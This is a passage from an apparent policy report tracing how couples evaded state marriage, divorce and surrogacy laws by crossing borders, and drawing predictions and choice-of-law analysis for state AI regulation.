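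The trade in out-of-state divorces ended because the strict states reformed their own laws, not because of these rulings. New York added new grounds for divorce in the late 1960s, California adopted no-fault divorce in 1970, and by the mid-1980s most other states had some version of it. Nevada still has its six-week rule, though few people now need it. There is little evidence that the travellers forced the strict states to change. The historians Lawrence Friedman and Robert Percival, whom Higdon quotes, thought that broader pressures for reform mattered more than the divorce mills. Some forum shopping survives, and *Marriage and Divorce* (2023), a survey of state law, devotes a part to it. People now do it mainly to get a better division of property, since nearly every state will grant the divorce itself.

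### How many couples avoided the law by travelling?

Court cases show that evasion was possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it was. Two studies by economists come closer.

In *Changing the Price of Marriage*, Buckles, Guldi and Price (2011) studied laws that required couples to take a blood test before they could get a marriage licence. In 1980, 34 states had such a law, and by the study's count all but one of them had repealed it by 2008. Because states repealed their laws in different years, the economists could compare the change in licences in a repealing state with the change over the same period in states that still had the law. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that a blood-test requirement was associated with a 6.1 percent drop in the licences a state issued.

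That figure combines couples who married in a state without the test and couples who delayed marriage or never married. About 61 of every 1,000 licences that a state would otherwise have issued were missing, so net travel to other states could explain roughly 61 at most. The number explained by travel is probably lower, because the economists also found support for their result in survey data on individuals, where couples count as married even if they married in another state. The comparison may also exaggerate the drop somewhat, because each couple who crossed into a state without the test added a licence there as well as removing one at home.

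Minimum marriage ages gave people a stronger reason to avoid the law than blood tests did, because a test took only a little time and money, while a seventeen-year-old in a strict state might have to wait a year. Blank, Charles and Sallee (2009), in *A Cautionary Tale about the Use of Administrative Data*, measured the effect of these age laws using both official marriage records and the census. States compile the marriage records from the weddings held there and the ages couples give, whereas in the census people reported afterwards how old they had been when they married.

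The age laws appeared to work much better in the official records than in the census. If a girl of seventeen lived in a state with a minimum age of eighteen, she could marry across the border, leaving no record in her home state, or marry at home and claim to be eighteen, leaving a false one. Either way, the law would seem to have prevented a marriage that took place. Blank and colleagues attribute the gap to both kinds of avoidance, and neither study's main estimate isolates the couples who married in another state. Still, the census comparison suggests that a good deal of the apparent obedience to the age laws was avoidance, some of it by couples who married at home.

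### From non-recognition to a federal rule for same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage reopened the question of whether states had to recognise each other's marriages, just as the older disagreements were fading. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state would need a compelling reason to deny licences to same-sex couples. Supporters and opponents began to assume that if Hawaii allowed such marriages, couples would fly there to marry and then use the Full Faith and Credit Clause to force every other state to recognise their marriages.

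Congress responded with the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which defined marriage for federal purposes as the union of a man and a woman and provided that no state had to recognize a same-sex marriage from elsewhere. Many scholars thought the second provision unnecessary, because states had always been free to refuse a marriage that offended a strong local policy. The law professor Cass Sunstein told Congress that the act was "probably either pointless or unconstitutional". *Faithful Unions* (Aviel, 2018) discusses a serious counterargument, made by some scholars, that the Full Faith and Credit Clause stops states from rejecting each other's laws merely because they disapprove of them.

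The fear had large effects, whether or not it was sound. Hawaii amended its constitution and never had to issue the licences. But Grossman counted 44 states that explicitly banned same-sex marriage by October 2005, 38 of which also refused to recognise same-sex marriages from other states. Many of the new laws ruled out the older case-by-case approach, under which a judge could honour a marriage for one purpose, such as inheritance, while rejecting it for others.

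Massachusetts began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples in May 2004, and its governor, Mitt Romney, revived the state's 1913 evasion statute, which had been designed partly to help other states enforce bans on interracial marriage. FindLaw's *Same-Sex Couples Prepare to Marry in Massachusetts* recounts that the law, modelled on the uniform act, gave officials a ground for turning away couples from out of state. The state's highest court upheld the law's use in 2006, and the legislature repealed it in 2008.

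*The Legal Regulation of Gay and Lesbian Families as Interstate Immigration Law* (Abramowicz, 2012) describes how some couples who married and then moved to another state could not divorce. Their new state would not dissolve a marriage it did not recognise, and the state where they had married required one spouse to live there before it would grant a divorce. A Pennsylvania court refused one such couple a divorce in 2010. The contrast between statutes and judgments appeared here too, since a parent who had adopted a partner's child through a court could rely on that order in every state, while a spouse could not rely on the marriage.

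The Supreme Court struck down the federal definition of marriage in *United States v. Windsor* (2013). In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), it held that the Fourteenth Amendment requires every state to license same-sex marriages and to recognise those from other states. The lead plaintiff, Jim Obergefell, had flown from Ohio to Maryland to marry his dying partner, and Ohio would not name him as the surviving spouse on the death certificate. The Court ruled for him without deciding whether the Full Faith and Credit Clause also required Ohio to recognise the marriage.

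Congress added a second protection in the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022, which repealed the Defense of Marriage Act. State officials may not refuse to recognise another state's marriage between two people because of their sex, race, ethnicity or national origin. The federal government must recognise a marriage between two people if it was valid in the state where they entered it. The act does not require any state to issue marriage licences, so if the Court overruled *Obergefell*, some states could stop marrying same-sex couples. They would still have to recognise the marriages of same-sex couples who married in another state, because the act makes the place-of-celebration rule, previously a courtesy between states, mandatory for those couples. A state can still apply its own policy to marriages between cousins or involving minors.

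### Weddings by video

These couples all had to travel, but in 2020 Utah County, Utah, began to let people obtain a licence online and marry by video call, with the officiant in Utah and the couple anywhere in the world. The service appealed particularly to Israelis, because Israel has no civil marriage and couples whom the religious authorities would not marry had long travelled to places such as Cyprus. In 2023 Israel's Supreme Court ordered the government to register marriages made through Utah.

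Online weddings remove most of the cost that used to limit evasion. A Reno divorce meant paying six weeks of rent, while an online Utah wedding requires a fee and an internet connection. Online weddings also make it harder to apply a rule that depends on where a couple celebrated the marriage. Utah County treats the ceremony as taking place in Utah, where the officiant is. A strict state could argue that the couple exchanged vows within its borders, so its law governs and there is no out-of-state marriage to recognise. The Respect for Marriage Act would not clearly prevent this, because a state that rejected every remote wedding would not be discriminating by sex or race.

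## What happened when surrogacy arrangements crossed state lines?

In surrogacy, a woman agrees to carry a child for other people, known as the intended parents, who can often choose the state where the child is born. In traditional surrogacy, the surrogate conceives by artificial insemination, so the child is genetically hers. In gestational surrogacy, a clinic creates an embryo from another woman's egg and transfers it to the surrogate's womb. Gestational surrogacy has largely replaced the traditional kind, partly because it allows both intended parents to be genetic parents.

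The parties normally sign a contract covering pay, medical care and who will raise the child. If a state gives the contract no effect, older rules make the woman who gives birth the mother and presume that her husband, if she has one, is the father. The couple who arranged the surrogacy may then have to adopt their own genetic child. Many states let them avoid this with a pre-birth order, a court judgment that names them as the parents before the child is born.

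*Surrogacy laws are all over the map* (Axios, 2026) cites a count by the information service Surrogacy360 in which 31 states enforce surrogacy contracts, at least within limits, one treats them as void, and 17 do not regulate them. The 31 states' rules differ considerably. Louisiana enforces a contract only for a married couple who supply both the egg and the sperm, which excludes single people and same-sex couples. Virginia lets the surrogate recover her expenses but not earn a fee. In Illinois, a contract can oblige the surrogate to accept medical treatment that she later objects to, while some other states leave every medical decision to her. The intended parents and the surrogate may therefore prefer different states' laws.

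### Opposite answers in New Jersey and California

*Matter of Baby M*, decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey in 1988, arose from a traditional surrogacy. William Stern agreed in 1985 to pay Mary Beth Whitehead $10,000 to bear his child and give it up, and paid a New York agency another $7,500 for arranging the contract. The court presumed that his wife, Elizabeth, did not sign so that the deal would fall outside New Jersey's law against baby-selling. Whitehead handed over the baby three days after the birth but could not bear the separation, and got the child back by asking for one more week. When Stern obtained a custody order, she and her husband fled to Florida with the baby and moved among about twenty hotels, motels and houses. A Florida court ordered them to return the child, and the police enforced the order.

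New Jersey's highest court held the contract void. It called the payment "illegal, perhaps criminal, and potentially degrading to women", cancelled Elizabeth Stern's adoption and restored Whitehead as the legal mother. William Stern still won custody, but only because the court thought this was best for the child, a ground on which any separated father might win.

Five years later, the Supreme Court of California upheld a surrogacy contract for the same fee in *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993). Mark and Crispina Calvert supplied the sperm and egg, and Anna Johnson carried the embryo. She fell out with them during the pregnancy and threatened to keep the child unless they paid the rest of the fee. California's parentage statute accepted both birth and genetics as proof of motherhood, but the court held that a child could have only one natural mother. It chose Crispina Calvert because she was the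 one who had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child. The court treated the $10,000 as payment for pregnancy and labour, not for giving up parental rights.

The two rulings reached different results on different facts. Whitehead was the child's genetic mother, and the California court refused to apply adoption law to Johnson partly because she had no genetic link to the child she carried. Still, a couple looking for a surrogate in 1993 could see that California offered legal security that New Jersey did not. California's rule also came from judges, after the governor vetoed a bill regulating surrogacy that the legislature had passed in 1992.

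### Choosing a state by contract

Between the two decisions, Appleton (1990) published *Surrogacy arrangements and the conflict of laws*, an 84-page law review article on the legal conflicts that surrogacy can create between states. Choice-of-law rules are hard to apply to surrogacy because one arrangement can involve several states, each of which can claim an interest but none of which controls the whole arrangement. *Federalism, Science, and State Regulation of Reproduction* notes that a clinic may create an embryo in one state with eggs and sperm from others, a woman may give birth in yet another, and the child may grow up somewhere else.

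Lawyers came to treat the choice of state as part of planning a surrogacy. In *Surrogacy*, Morrissey (2015) surveys the law state by state and advises minimising risk by proceeding in a state where surrogacy is legal.

*Hodas v. Morin* (2004), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, shows how such a plan could work. In April 2003, a married couple from Connecticut signed a contract with a gestational carrier from New York and her husband. Under the contract, Massachusetts law would govern and the carrier would try to give birth at a hospital in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. The couple said the hospital was good and about halfway between the two homes, but they also expected to get a pre-birth order in Massachusetts.

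| State | Link to the arrangement | Law at the time | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Home of the genetic parents; place of the embryo transfer | No express ban | Its residents were to become the parents |
| New York | Home of the carrier and her husband | Surrogacy contracts void | Protecting women from exploitation and preserving the carrier's possible parental rights |
| Massachusetts | Planned birth, some prenatal care, the birth record | Courts accepted some gestational contracts | Settling quickly who is responsible for children born there |

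A Massachusetts judge dismissed the couple's request because none of the four adults lived in the state. The high court disagreed. The statute that gave the trial court its power had no residence requirement, unlike the state's divorce law. The carrier and her husband had accepted the court's jurisdiction by agreeing to the judgment. The hospital was a Massachusetts company, and the high court doubted that any other state could order it to report the couple's names to Massachusetts officials.

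The court still had to decide whether to uphold the contract's choice-of-law clause. It followed the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American doctrine, which upholds the parties' choice with two exceptions. One applies if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and the parties had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. That exception did not apply because the planned birth and the prenatal care were easily enough to establish a substantial relationship.

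The other exception concerns public policy. New York's ban could override the clause only if the clause offended a fundamental New York policy, New York had a materially greater interest than Massachusetts, and New York law would have governed if the contract had not chosen a law. The court called it "a close question" whether New York's policy and interest were strong enough, but it did not have to decide because the last condition was not met. The parties had probably negotiated in New York or Connecticut, the embryo transfer took place in Connecticut, the carrier spent most of her pregnancy in New York, and the birth would be in Massachusetts. Under the Restatement, courts should honour the clause when a contract's links are spread across states like this.

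Spreading the arrangement across three states therefore made the clause harder to challenge, but it still depended on the birth taking place in Massachusetts. The court noted that an order about Massachusetts birth records would mean little if the child was born elsewhere. The decision was also narrow, since nobody opposed the couple's request and the court did not rule on the contract's other terms. A carrier who changed her mind and sued in New York might well have found a court that applied New York's ban.

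Massachusetts had been less willing to apply another state's law when the surrogate was its own resident. In *R.R. v. M.H.* (1998), a Rhode Island couple had contracted with a Massachusetts woman, who was to receive $10,000 and was the child's genetic mother. The contract chose Rhode Island law, but the child was conceived and born in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied Massachusetts law and held the contract invalid. The two cases differ in more than the surrogate's residence, but they suggest that a choice-of-law clause is weakest when the surrogate's home, the pregnancy and the birth are all in one state whose law would invalidate the contract.

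### Why parents want a judgment before they go home

If intended parents return home with only a surrogacy contract, courts there may refuse to enforce it on public-policy grounds. Courts cannot refuse to recognize another state's judgment on those grounds, but before 2016 it was unclear how far a judgment protected parents whose home state disapproved of them. Sanders (2011), in *Interstate Recognition of Parent-Child Relationships*, described the doctrine on parentage and adoption as confused, noted that federal appeals courts had split, and argued that parents should rely on their constitutional right to due process instead.

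The U.S. Supreme Court removed much of the doubt in *V.L. v. E.L.* (2016), a case about adoption rather than surrogacy. V.L. and E.L. had been a couple for many years, and E.L. had given birth to three children. *U.S. Supreme Court to Alabama* (Bluestone, 2016) recounts that the two women rented a house in Georgia, where a court let V.L. adopt the children while E.L. remained their mother. After the couple separated, V.L. asked an Alabama court to enforce her rights. Alabama's highest court refused, reasoning that Georgia law allowed such an adoption only if the birth mother gave up her own rights.

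The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, without hearing oral argument. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court restores woman's right to be a mother*, it held that a state may not disregard another state's judgment just because it thinks the judgment is wrong on the merits. The exception for judgments issued without jurisdiction, which had undone some Nevada divorces, did not apply. The Constitutional Accountability Center explains that whether the Georgia judge had misapplied Georgia's adoption law was a question about the merits. If every legal error counted as a lack of jurisdiction, states could reopen almost any judgment they disliked.

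The same reasoning should protect a surrogacy judgment from a court with jurisdiction, which is why couples such as the one in *Hodas* want an order even when nobody disputes their claim. The order protects them against officials and judges outside the agreement, and against a surrogate or former partner who later contests their claim. But the reasoning does not guarantee that a court will issue the order. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *As Surrogacy Surges, New Parents Seek Legal Protections* (2017) describes two married men from Virginia whose surrogate gave birth in Wisconsin. A judge there declared the baby an orphan instead of giving it to the couple or the surrogate. The couple later won custody, and the judge resigned.

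### Who can afford to cross a border?

In the early 2020s, American agencies typically offered first-time surrogates base pay of $35,000 to $55,000. Intended parents also pay for fertility treatment, lawyers and the agency. Flights and a hotel near the birth cost little by comparison, and the parents do not have to live in the surrogate's state, unlike Nevada's divorce-seekers, who had to live in Reno. A ban at home therefore probably stopped few people who could have afforded a paid surrogate, though it made the process more awkward. Supporters of repeal in New York complained that residents had to rely on professionals who were not accountable to them in New York and litigate any disputes in another state.

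The number of people involved is small. *Mapping the path to domestic surrogacy* reports that 21,649 children were born through gestational surrogacy in the United States between 2014 and 2020, or about 3,100 a year. In 2013, 18.5 percent of such births involved clients who lived outside the country. These figures do not separately count Americans who used a surrogate in another state. *Gestational surrogacy at a moral crossroads* reports that gestational carriers accounted for 4.4 percent of American births from assisted reproduction in 2021.

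### Did the traffic change the law?

States reacted to *Baby M* with bans. Six had prohibited surrogacy contracts or declared them void by late 1988, and New York followed in 1992. States later began to permit surrogacy, and 22 of the 27 surrogacy schemes that states and the District of Columbia had enacted by about 2020 were permissive. Pew counted six states that banned commercial surrogacy in 2017: Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska, New Jersey, New York and Washington. Four of them have since allowed it, starting with New Jersey and Washington. New York's Child-Parent Security Act took effect in 2021, and Michigan, which had treated paid surrogacy as a crime, followed in 2025. Axios also lists new rules in Massachusetts and Illinois in 2025 and in Oregon and Hawaii in 2026.

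Travel to other states influenced the debate in New York. Brad Hoylman, the state senator who sponsored the bill to lift the ban, had gone to California with his husband to have a child through a surrogate. According to Pew, he hoped New Yorkers would no longer have to leave the state to do so. His experience made the ban look both burdensome and easy to avoid.

The timing makes it less likely that travel to other states was the main reason New York ended its ban. New Yorkers could arrange surrogacy in California from 1993, yet New York kept its ban for another 28 years. Travel may have prolonged the ban, since people with the money and influence to fight it could have a child in California instead. Other things changed in the meantime. Gestational surrogacy removed the genetic tie between surrogate and child that had made *Baby M* so painful, and same-sex couples gained the right to marry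 and wider acceptance as parents.

Massachusetts had less reason than New York to legislate to keep its residents from leaving, because *Hodas* had made it a destination for couples from stricter states. The pressure there came at least partly from its own courts. The state's guide, *Massachusetts law about surrogate parenting*, quotes a 2021 opinion in which an appeals court complained that the details of a valid contract were still "largely undefined". The legislature passed a surrogacy statute in 2024.

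New York's law also does not seem designed to attract out-of-state customers. *Paid Surrogacy in the State of New York* (Women's Bar Association of the State of New York, 2023) lists among the law's conditions that at least one intended parent must have lived in the state for six months. This requirement excludes many visitors, unlike Nevada's six-week residency rule for divorce. Cross-border surrogacy gave reformers a good argument and at least one determined sponsor, but the evidence fits a broader change of opinion better than competition among states for customers.

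### Three attempts at a uniform law

The body that had drafted the failed marriage evasion act also tried to make surrogacy law uniform. Its Uniform Status of Children of Assisted Conception Act of 1988 let states choose between Alternative A, which allowed surrogacy contracts if a court approved them in advance, and Alternative B, which made them void. Virginia adopted a version of Alternative A, and North Dakota adopted Alternative B. Even if every state had adopted the act, couples would still have had a reason to travel from states that chose B to states that chose A.

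The Uniform Parentage Act of 2000, revised in 2002, dropped the option of a ban but still required a court to approve the contract beforehand. It also required either the surrogate or the intended parents to have lived in the state for at least 90 days. The official comment, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted in *Hodas*, said the purpose was to "discourage forum shopping". The surrogacy part was optional, and only Texas and Utah enacted it.

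The 2017 version of the act is much easier for nonresidents to use. If none of the parties lives in the state, they need only one medical procedure, medical evaluation or mental-health consultation there. The act no longer requires a court to approve gestational contracts in advance, but it keeps that requirement for traditional surrogacy, in which the surrogate is the genetic mother and can withdraw her consent until 72 hours after the birth. States have adopted the 2017 act slowly, and most of the 31 where contracts are now enforceable got there through their own statutes and court decisions. Some have borrowed from the act. *Mass. General Laws c.209C § 28F* (2024) in Massachusetts, for instance, follows it in letting either side end a gestational agreement at any time before an embryo transfer.

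## What does the family-law record predict for AI laws, and where does the comparison fail?

The history of marriage, divorce and surrogacy suggests five predictions about state AI laws. The predictions and their proposed tests are extrapolations, because the historians, economists and judges this history draws on were not writing about AI. The main scholar who applies family law to AI does so for a different purpose.

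### 1. People with money evade restrictive laws more than people without it

The cost of evading a law affects who can evade it. A banker could afford six weeks in Reno for a divorce more easily than the banker's clerk could, but both can afford an online Utah wedding. Rich and poor people should therefore evade a law at similar rates when evasion is cheap.

To evade an AI law, a company must spend money on legal advice, restructuring and product changes that take it outside the statute's definitions. A large company can spread that cost over millions of customers. It should therefore be more likely to evade a law such as Colorado's act on automated decisions, while small companies comply, leave the market or violate the law and hope to avoid detection. The frontier-developer statutes are a poor test of this prediction, because any company that can train a model large enough to be covered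 can also afford lawyers.

Users may not fit the prediction, because a teenager can get around a state's age checks with a virtual private network, a cheap or free service that makes a phone appear to be somewhere else. The prediction is wrong if ordinary users evade AI laws as often as large companies do, or if large companies comply while small ones use loopholes.

### 2. Court judgments cross state lines where statutes and contracts do not

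This prediction follows from the stronger protection that the Full Faith and Credit Clause gives to judgments. *Family Law*, a report for Congress (Smith, 2005), cites *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), which was not a family-law case. The Supreme Court made Mississippi honour a Missouri judgment based on a futures contract, even though Mississippi had outlawed such contracts. By the same reasoning, if a Californian wins damages from a chatbot operator under SB 243, a Texas court should help collect the money even if Texas law gives no such right to sue.

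The prediction concerns only what judges must do, and a judge may still choose to apply another state's statute. *Dobbs and the Civil Dimension of Extraterritorial Abortion Regulation* calls the reach of state law across borders in civil suits "a common, routine effect of choice-of-law analysis".

Some court orders are also harder to enforce in other states. Courts can change a custody order as a child's circumstances change, so other states did not have to treat it as final. Smith describes how each parent could hold a valid custody order from a different state, until Congress largely solved the problem with the Parental Kidnapping Prevention Act of 1980. An order requiring a developer to alter a safety feature and report back to the judge might also be open to revision, which would make it harder to enforce in other states than an award of money.

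The prediction would fail if courts refused to honour final judgments under AI laws, or if states found lawful ways to cancel them. States have already made such attempts in abortion law. Texas's S.B. 8 of 2021 relies on private lawsuits to enforce a ban on abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, and California then barred its courts from enforcing S.B. 8 judgments. *The Full Faith and Credit Clause and the Puzzle of Abortion Laws*, by Zambrano, Mastrodimos and Valente, describes California's bar as hard to defend under the clause. *Comity and Clawback Statutes After S.B. 8* considers a less direct method, in which a state formally honours the judgment but lets the losing party sue to get the money back.

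Even if the prediction is right, it may matter little. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions in AI disputes, found that claims often ended because the plaintiff lacked standing to sue or had agreed to arbitration. Such cases leave no court award for another state to honour.

### 3. States agree on procedure long before they agree on contested substance

Two states that disagree about who should raise a child can still agree on which state's court decides. Each keeps its own policy and gains some assurance that the other will respect its orders. By July 2025, every state except Massachusetts had adopted the 1997 uniform act on custody jurisdiction, according to Senator John Velis' *Senate Acts to Reform Child Custody Law to Conform with National Standards*. All the states have also adopted a uniform act under which only one state's child support order applies at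 a time. Uniform acts on contested substantive questions, such as the marriage evasion act, mostly failed.

If AI laws follow this pattern, states will share incident-report forms or accept each other's audits before they agree on whether an employer is liable for a hiring tool with unequal results. Some evidence already points the other way. California and New York wrote very similar duties for frontier developers, yet neither accepts compliance with the other's reporting rule in place of its own. *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, Hayden's summary of research for the Institute for Family Studies, likewise finds a growing consensus in state AI laws rather than the dire patchwork that the Trump administration describes.

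The prediction could still hold if frontier safety reports are not contested, but testing it would then require an independent way to identify contested issues. Opposite answers from legislatures are one sign, and Illinois and Texas gave them on whether an AI tool's unequal results can break the law without intent to discriminate. If those two states come to agree on that question before they share any procedure, the prediction is wrong.

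### 4. Permissive states gain business and supply the model that others copy

Nevada's divorce trade shows the first half of this mechanism, since the state kept the income while most of the consequences fell on visitors' home states. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Truth on the Market's *New York and the market for marriage law* (2011) argues that same-sex marriage in Massachusetts and then California put pressure on New York to act, much as competition had shaped company law. But New York kept its surrogacy ban long after California accepted the practice, so such pressure can be weak or very slow.

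Utah's AI Policy Act created a "learning laboratory" in which companies running pilot projects can get temporary relief from some rules, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The prediction would gain support if companies took their pilots to Utah and if other states then copied the programme.

It would lose support if legislatures mostly copied strict states, as New York did when it rewrote its frontier law to resemble California's. The advocacy group AFTF, which wants federal rules, says firms often follow California's regulations nationwide because complying separately in every market is impractical. That would be the California effect, which can occur without other legislatures copying the strict state.

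### 5. National uniformity comes through constitutional rulings, recognition rules or funding conditions more than through a federal code

To write a national code, Congress must settle a question on which the states disagree. The other routes avoid some of that difficulty. A constitutional ruling needs no vote in Congress. Under a recognition rule, such as the Respect for Marriage Act, Congress decides which state's law applies without having to decide which law is best. With a funding condition, Congress pays the states to pass the law themselves.

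The uniform child support act owes its complete success to a federal funding condition. Smith explains that the welfare reform law of 1996 required states to adopt the act to keep federal money for collecting child support. Kansas challenged the requirement in federal court and lost. Between 1917 and 2001, members of Congress proposed 33 constitutional amendments to permit a national marriage and divorce law, but none passed either house with the necessary majority. Recognition rules can also fail to pass. Senator Pat McCarran's bill to make states honour many out-of-state divorces passed the Senate in 1952 and 1953 but never became law.

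People have proposed similar routes for technology. The think tank AEI published a plan that would let a company operating nationally comply with any one state's privacy law. In *A Brief Moratorium on State AI Regulation?*, Razis and Cooper want Congress to pause state AI regulation and courts to honour the choice-of-law clauses in AI contracts. President Trump's December 2025 executive order tied certain federal funds to states' AI statutes, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whereas Congress itself set the condition in the child support case.

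A federal AI statute that replaced state laws with detailed national rules would count against the prediction, and it would have precedents outside family law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, for emerging technologies, Congress does not typically override state law without supplying a federal replacement.

### Where AI differs from marriage and surrogacy

A New Yorker had to travel to Nevada to get a divorce there, but people can use an AI service from home. This weakens the prediction that permissive states gain business. A Californian who pretends to be in Texas to use a chatbot spends nothing in Texas, so the state gains only if the company moves there, and the company has little reason to move if California's law still covers its users in California. Being able to use the service from home also weakens the first prediction for users, because they can evade a law without paying to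 travel.

**Using an AI service usually leaves no legal status behind.** A marriage or a parentage order lasts for years, so the couple's home state must eventually accept or reject it. A conversation with a chatbot creates nothing for the home state to recognise. This weakens the part of the fifth prediction about recognition rules, and it means that the second prediction will mostly be tested by awards of money. There may be exceptions. *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (Huntington, 2026) asks whether people can make an AI companion their health care proxy, who makes medical decisions for a patient unable to make them. A company's safety audit might also work like a marriage certificate if New York agreed to accept one carried out for Illinois.

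**A developer usually trains one model for all the states.** A state law that affects training can therefore change the product everywhere, whereas a wedding in one state does not change weddings in another. This makes it more likely that a strict state provides the legal template, contrary to the fourth prediction. It also gives companies a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single code, contrary to the fifth. The effect depends on the duty, because an operator can limit a notice to users in Utah but cannot cheaply retrain a model for them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog criticises the 2025 executive order for relying on "increasingly outdated assumptions about technological uniformity".

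**The evading party is often a large company.** Most couples wanted one divorce or one child, and then had little reason to keep fighting the law at home. An AI company faces the same law every day and can use one legal plan for millions of transactions, which strengthens the prediction that those with money can evade the law. It can also spend money on changing the law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that industry representatives were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws and that some wanted to weaken or repeal Colorado's original act, which the state has since replaced. Such lobbying makes a federal code more likely than the family-law record suggests.

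**Constitutional rights made marriage law uniform.** *Loving* and *Obergefell* rested on the rights of couples. No court has recognised a comparable right to use an unregulated chatbot, though companies can argue that a state law restricts speech or burdens interstate commerce. If they win, the court strikes down the state law but doesn't replace it with a common rule. Constitutional rulings could make AI law more uniform only by removing state laws, which weakens the fifth prediction.

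A more serious problem with that prediction is that the Constitution gives Congress little direct power over family law, which, Smith explains, is why supporters of a national divorce law proposed amendments. AI services sold across state lines fall much more plainly within Congress's power over interstate commerce. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of many state AI laws, argues that AI's links to interstate commerce and speech rule out analogies even to earlier technologies that states helped regulate. Congress's failure to write a marriage code is therefore poor evidence that it will not write an AI code. Political disagreement could still prevent one, just as it stopped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025.

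These differences affect the third prediction least because it concerns bargaining between legislatures, which want to keep their own policies on both custody and software.

### Family law as a guide to regulating AI companions

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, a draft of an article that the Minnesota Law Review published in 2025, Columbia law professor Clare Huntington uses family law to decide what AI rules should contain. Huntington considers chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or therapy. Users become attached to them and experience the relationship as real, although Huntington accepts that it is not reciprocal. States already try to support good relationships and limit the harm from abusive ones. Huntington argues that states have the same interest in relationships with chatbots, because technology companies hold power over people who have become attached to their products.

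Huntington borrows distinctions from existing law to suggest rules for chatbots. A friend can give advice about mental health without a licence, but a person who sells therapy needs one, so a company should have to meet standards before marketing a therapy chatbot. Adults might need only a warning label, while children might face an age limit or get a chatbot designed to seem less human.

The article favours seeking such rules from states, because federal action seems unlikely and states have traditionally regulated relationships. Huntington also thinks family law has often escaped political polarisation. For instance, every state allows parents to use reasonable corporal punishment, although people disagree strongly about it. Rules that protect children are also easier to pass than rules that restrict adults.

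States have since acted much as Huntington hoped. The ABA Journal reports that a New Hampshire law in force since January 2026 applies the state's child endangerment rules to chatbots that encourage self-harm, illegal drug use or sexually explicit conduct. Critics doubt that more state rules will help. In *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), ITIF objected to a North Carolina bill that would give platforms a "duty of loyalty" to users. It warned that companies unsure what this requires might make AI companions harder to use for everyone.

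Huntington's argument still applies despite most of the differences between marriage and AI, because it rests on attachment and does not depend on anyone crossing a state border. But it does not explain what happens when two states protect users of the same AI companion in incompatible ways. The corporal punishment example counts against the third prediction, since states reached the same answer on a contested question without a uniform act on procedure. Rules on children's chatbots could spread the same way.

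## Which state's law governs when an AI system built in one state affects people in another?

The answer depends first on who brings the case. An attorney general who sues a company under a state AI law enforces only that state's law, so the court doesn't choose between states' laws and only decides whether the statute reaches what the company did. Choice of law in the strict sense arises in private suits, where a person seeks compensation and more than one state's law could apply. Colorado's and Texas's AI laws create no new private right to sue, so much of the argument about them will concern their reach.

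Suppose a Texas company builds a model for ranking job applicants, and an employer in Chicago licenses it to fill a job there. A woman applies from her home in Denver, gets a low score and is rejected. She suspects the model scores women lower, although nobody designed it to.

### How far does each statute reach?

Courts usually presume that a legislature intends its statutes to apply only within the state unless the text indicates otherwise. Deciding where something happened is hard when it involved several states. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), drivers from across the country sued an insurer based in Illinois for specifying inferior parts when it paid for car repairs. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud act covers a transaction only if it takes place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The insurer's Illinois headquarters was not enough for the act to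 cover customers who had bought their policies and repaired their cars elsewhere.

In the hiring example, the job, the employer and the decision are all in Illinois, so there is a strong argument that the Illinois ban on AI with discriminatory effects applies. The employer could answer that the state's Human Rights Act declares a policy of protecting "all individuals within Illinois", which does not obviously include someone in Denver.

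Colorado's act expressly protects job applicants who live in the state, but it binds only developers and deployers "doing business in Colorado", a phrase it does not define. A Chicago employer with a Denver sales office would have trouble denying that it does business there. An employer whose only link to Colorado is this one application might be able to deny it, and a developer that sold its model only to the Chicago employer has a stronger argument. Texas's act covers companies that develop AI in Texas, but under that act the model's unequal results alone would not prove unlawful intent.

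These statutes can apply at the same time. The Illinois human rights agency and Colorado's attorney general could each act on the same rejection under their own state's law, without anyone having to decide which state had the better claim.

### How do courts choose a law in a private suit?

Suppose the applicant sues both companies for discrimination. The hardest issue is whether the developer is liable to her. Illinois's AI amendment places its duties on the employer, and Texas's AI act gives her no right to sue. Colorado's act still allows suits under existing discrimination law and divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, as long as the deployer used the model as the developer intended. If Colorado's discrimination law covers her complaint, the choice of law could determine whether the developer is liable.

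A federal court hearing a claim under state law normally uses the same choice-of-law method as the courts of the state where it sits. Michalski explains the main methods in *How to Survive the Culture Wars*, which considers how courts might handle abortion disputes between states after *Dobbs* (2022), the decision that ended the federal constitutional right to abortion.

The oldest method applies the law of the place of injury. About ten states still use it for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. The court looks for the last event needed to make the defendant liable, which is normally the harm. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), railway workers in Alabama failed to notice a defective link between two cars, and it broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman. Alabama law would have allowed him compensation, but Alabama's highest court applied Mississippi law,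 which did not. Colorado law would probably govern the Denver applicant's claim, because she suffered her loss at home, though the employer could reply that the loss occurred in Illinois because the job was in Chicago.

Under interest analysis, which the law professor Brainerd Currie developed in the 1950s, a court looks at the purpose of each state's law. If only one state's purpose is at stake, the court applies that state's law. If several are, or none is, it applies the law of its own state. Colorado has an interest in protecting its residents, Illinois has an interest in controlling how employers there hire, and Texas could claim an interest in shielding its developers from private suits. With three interested states, the applicant's choice of court would determine which law governs, so Michalski expects this method to encourage forum shopping.

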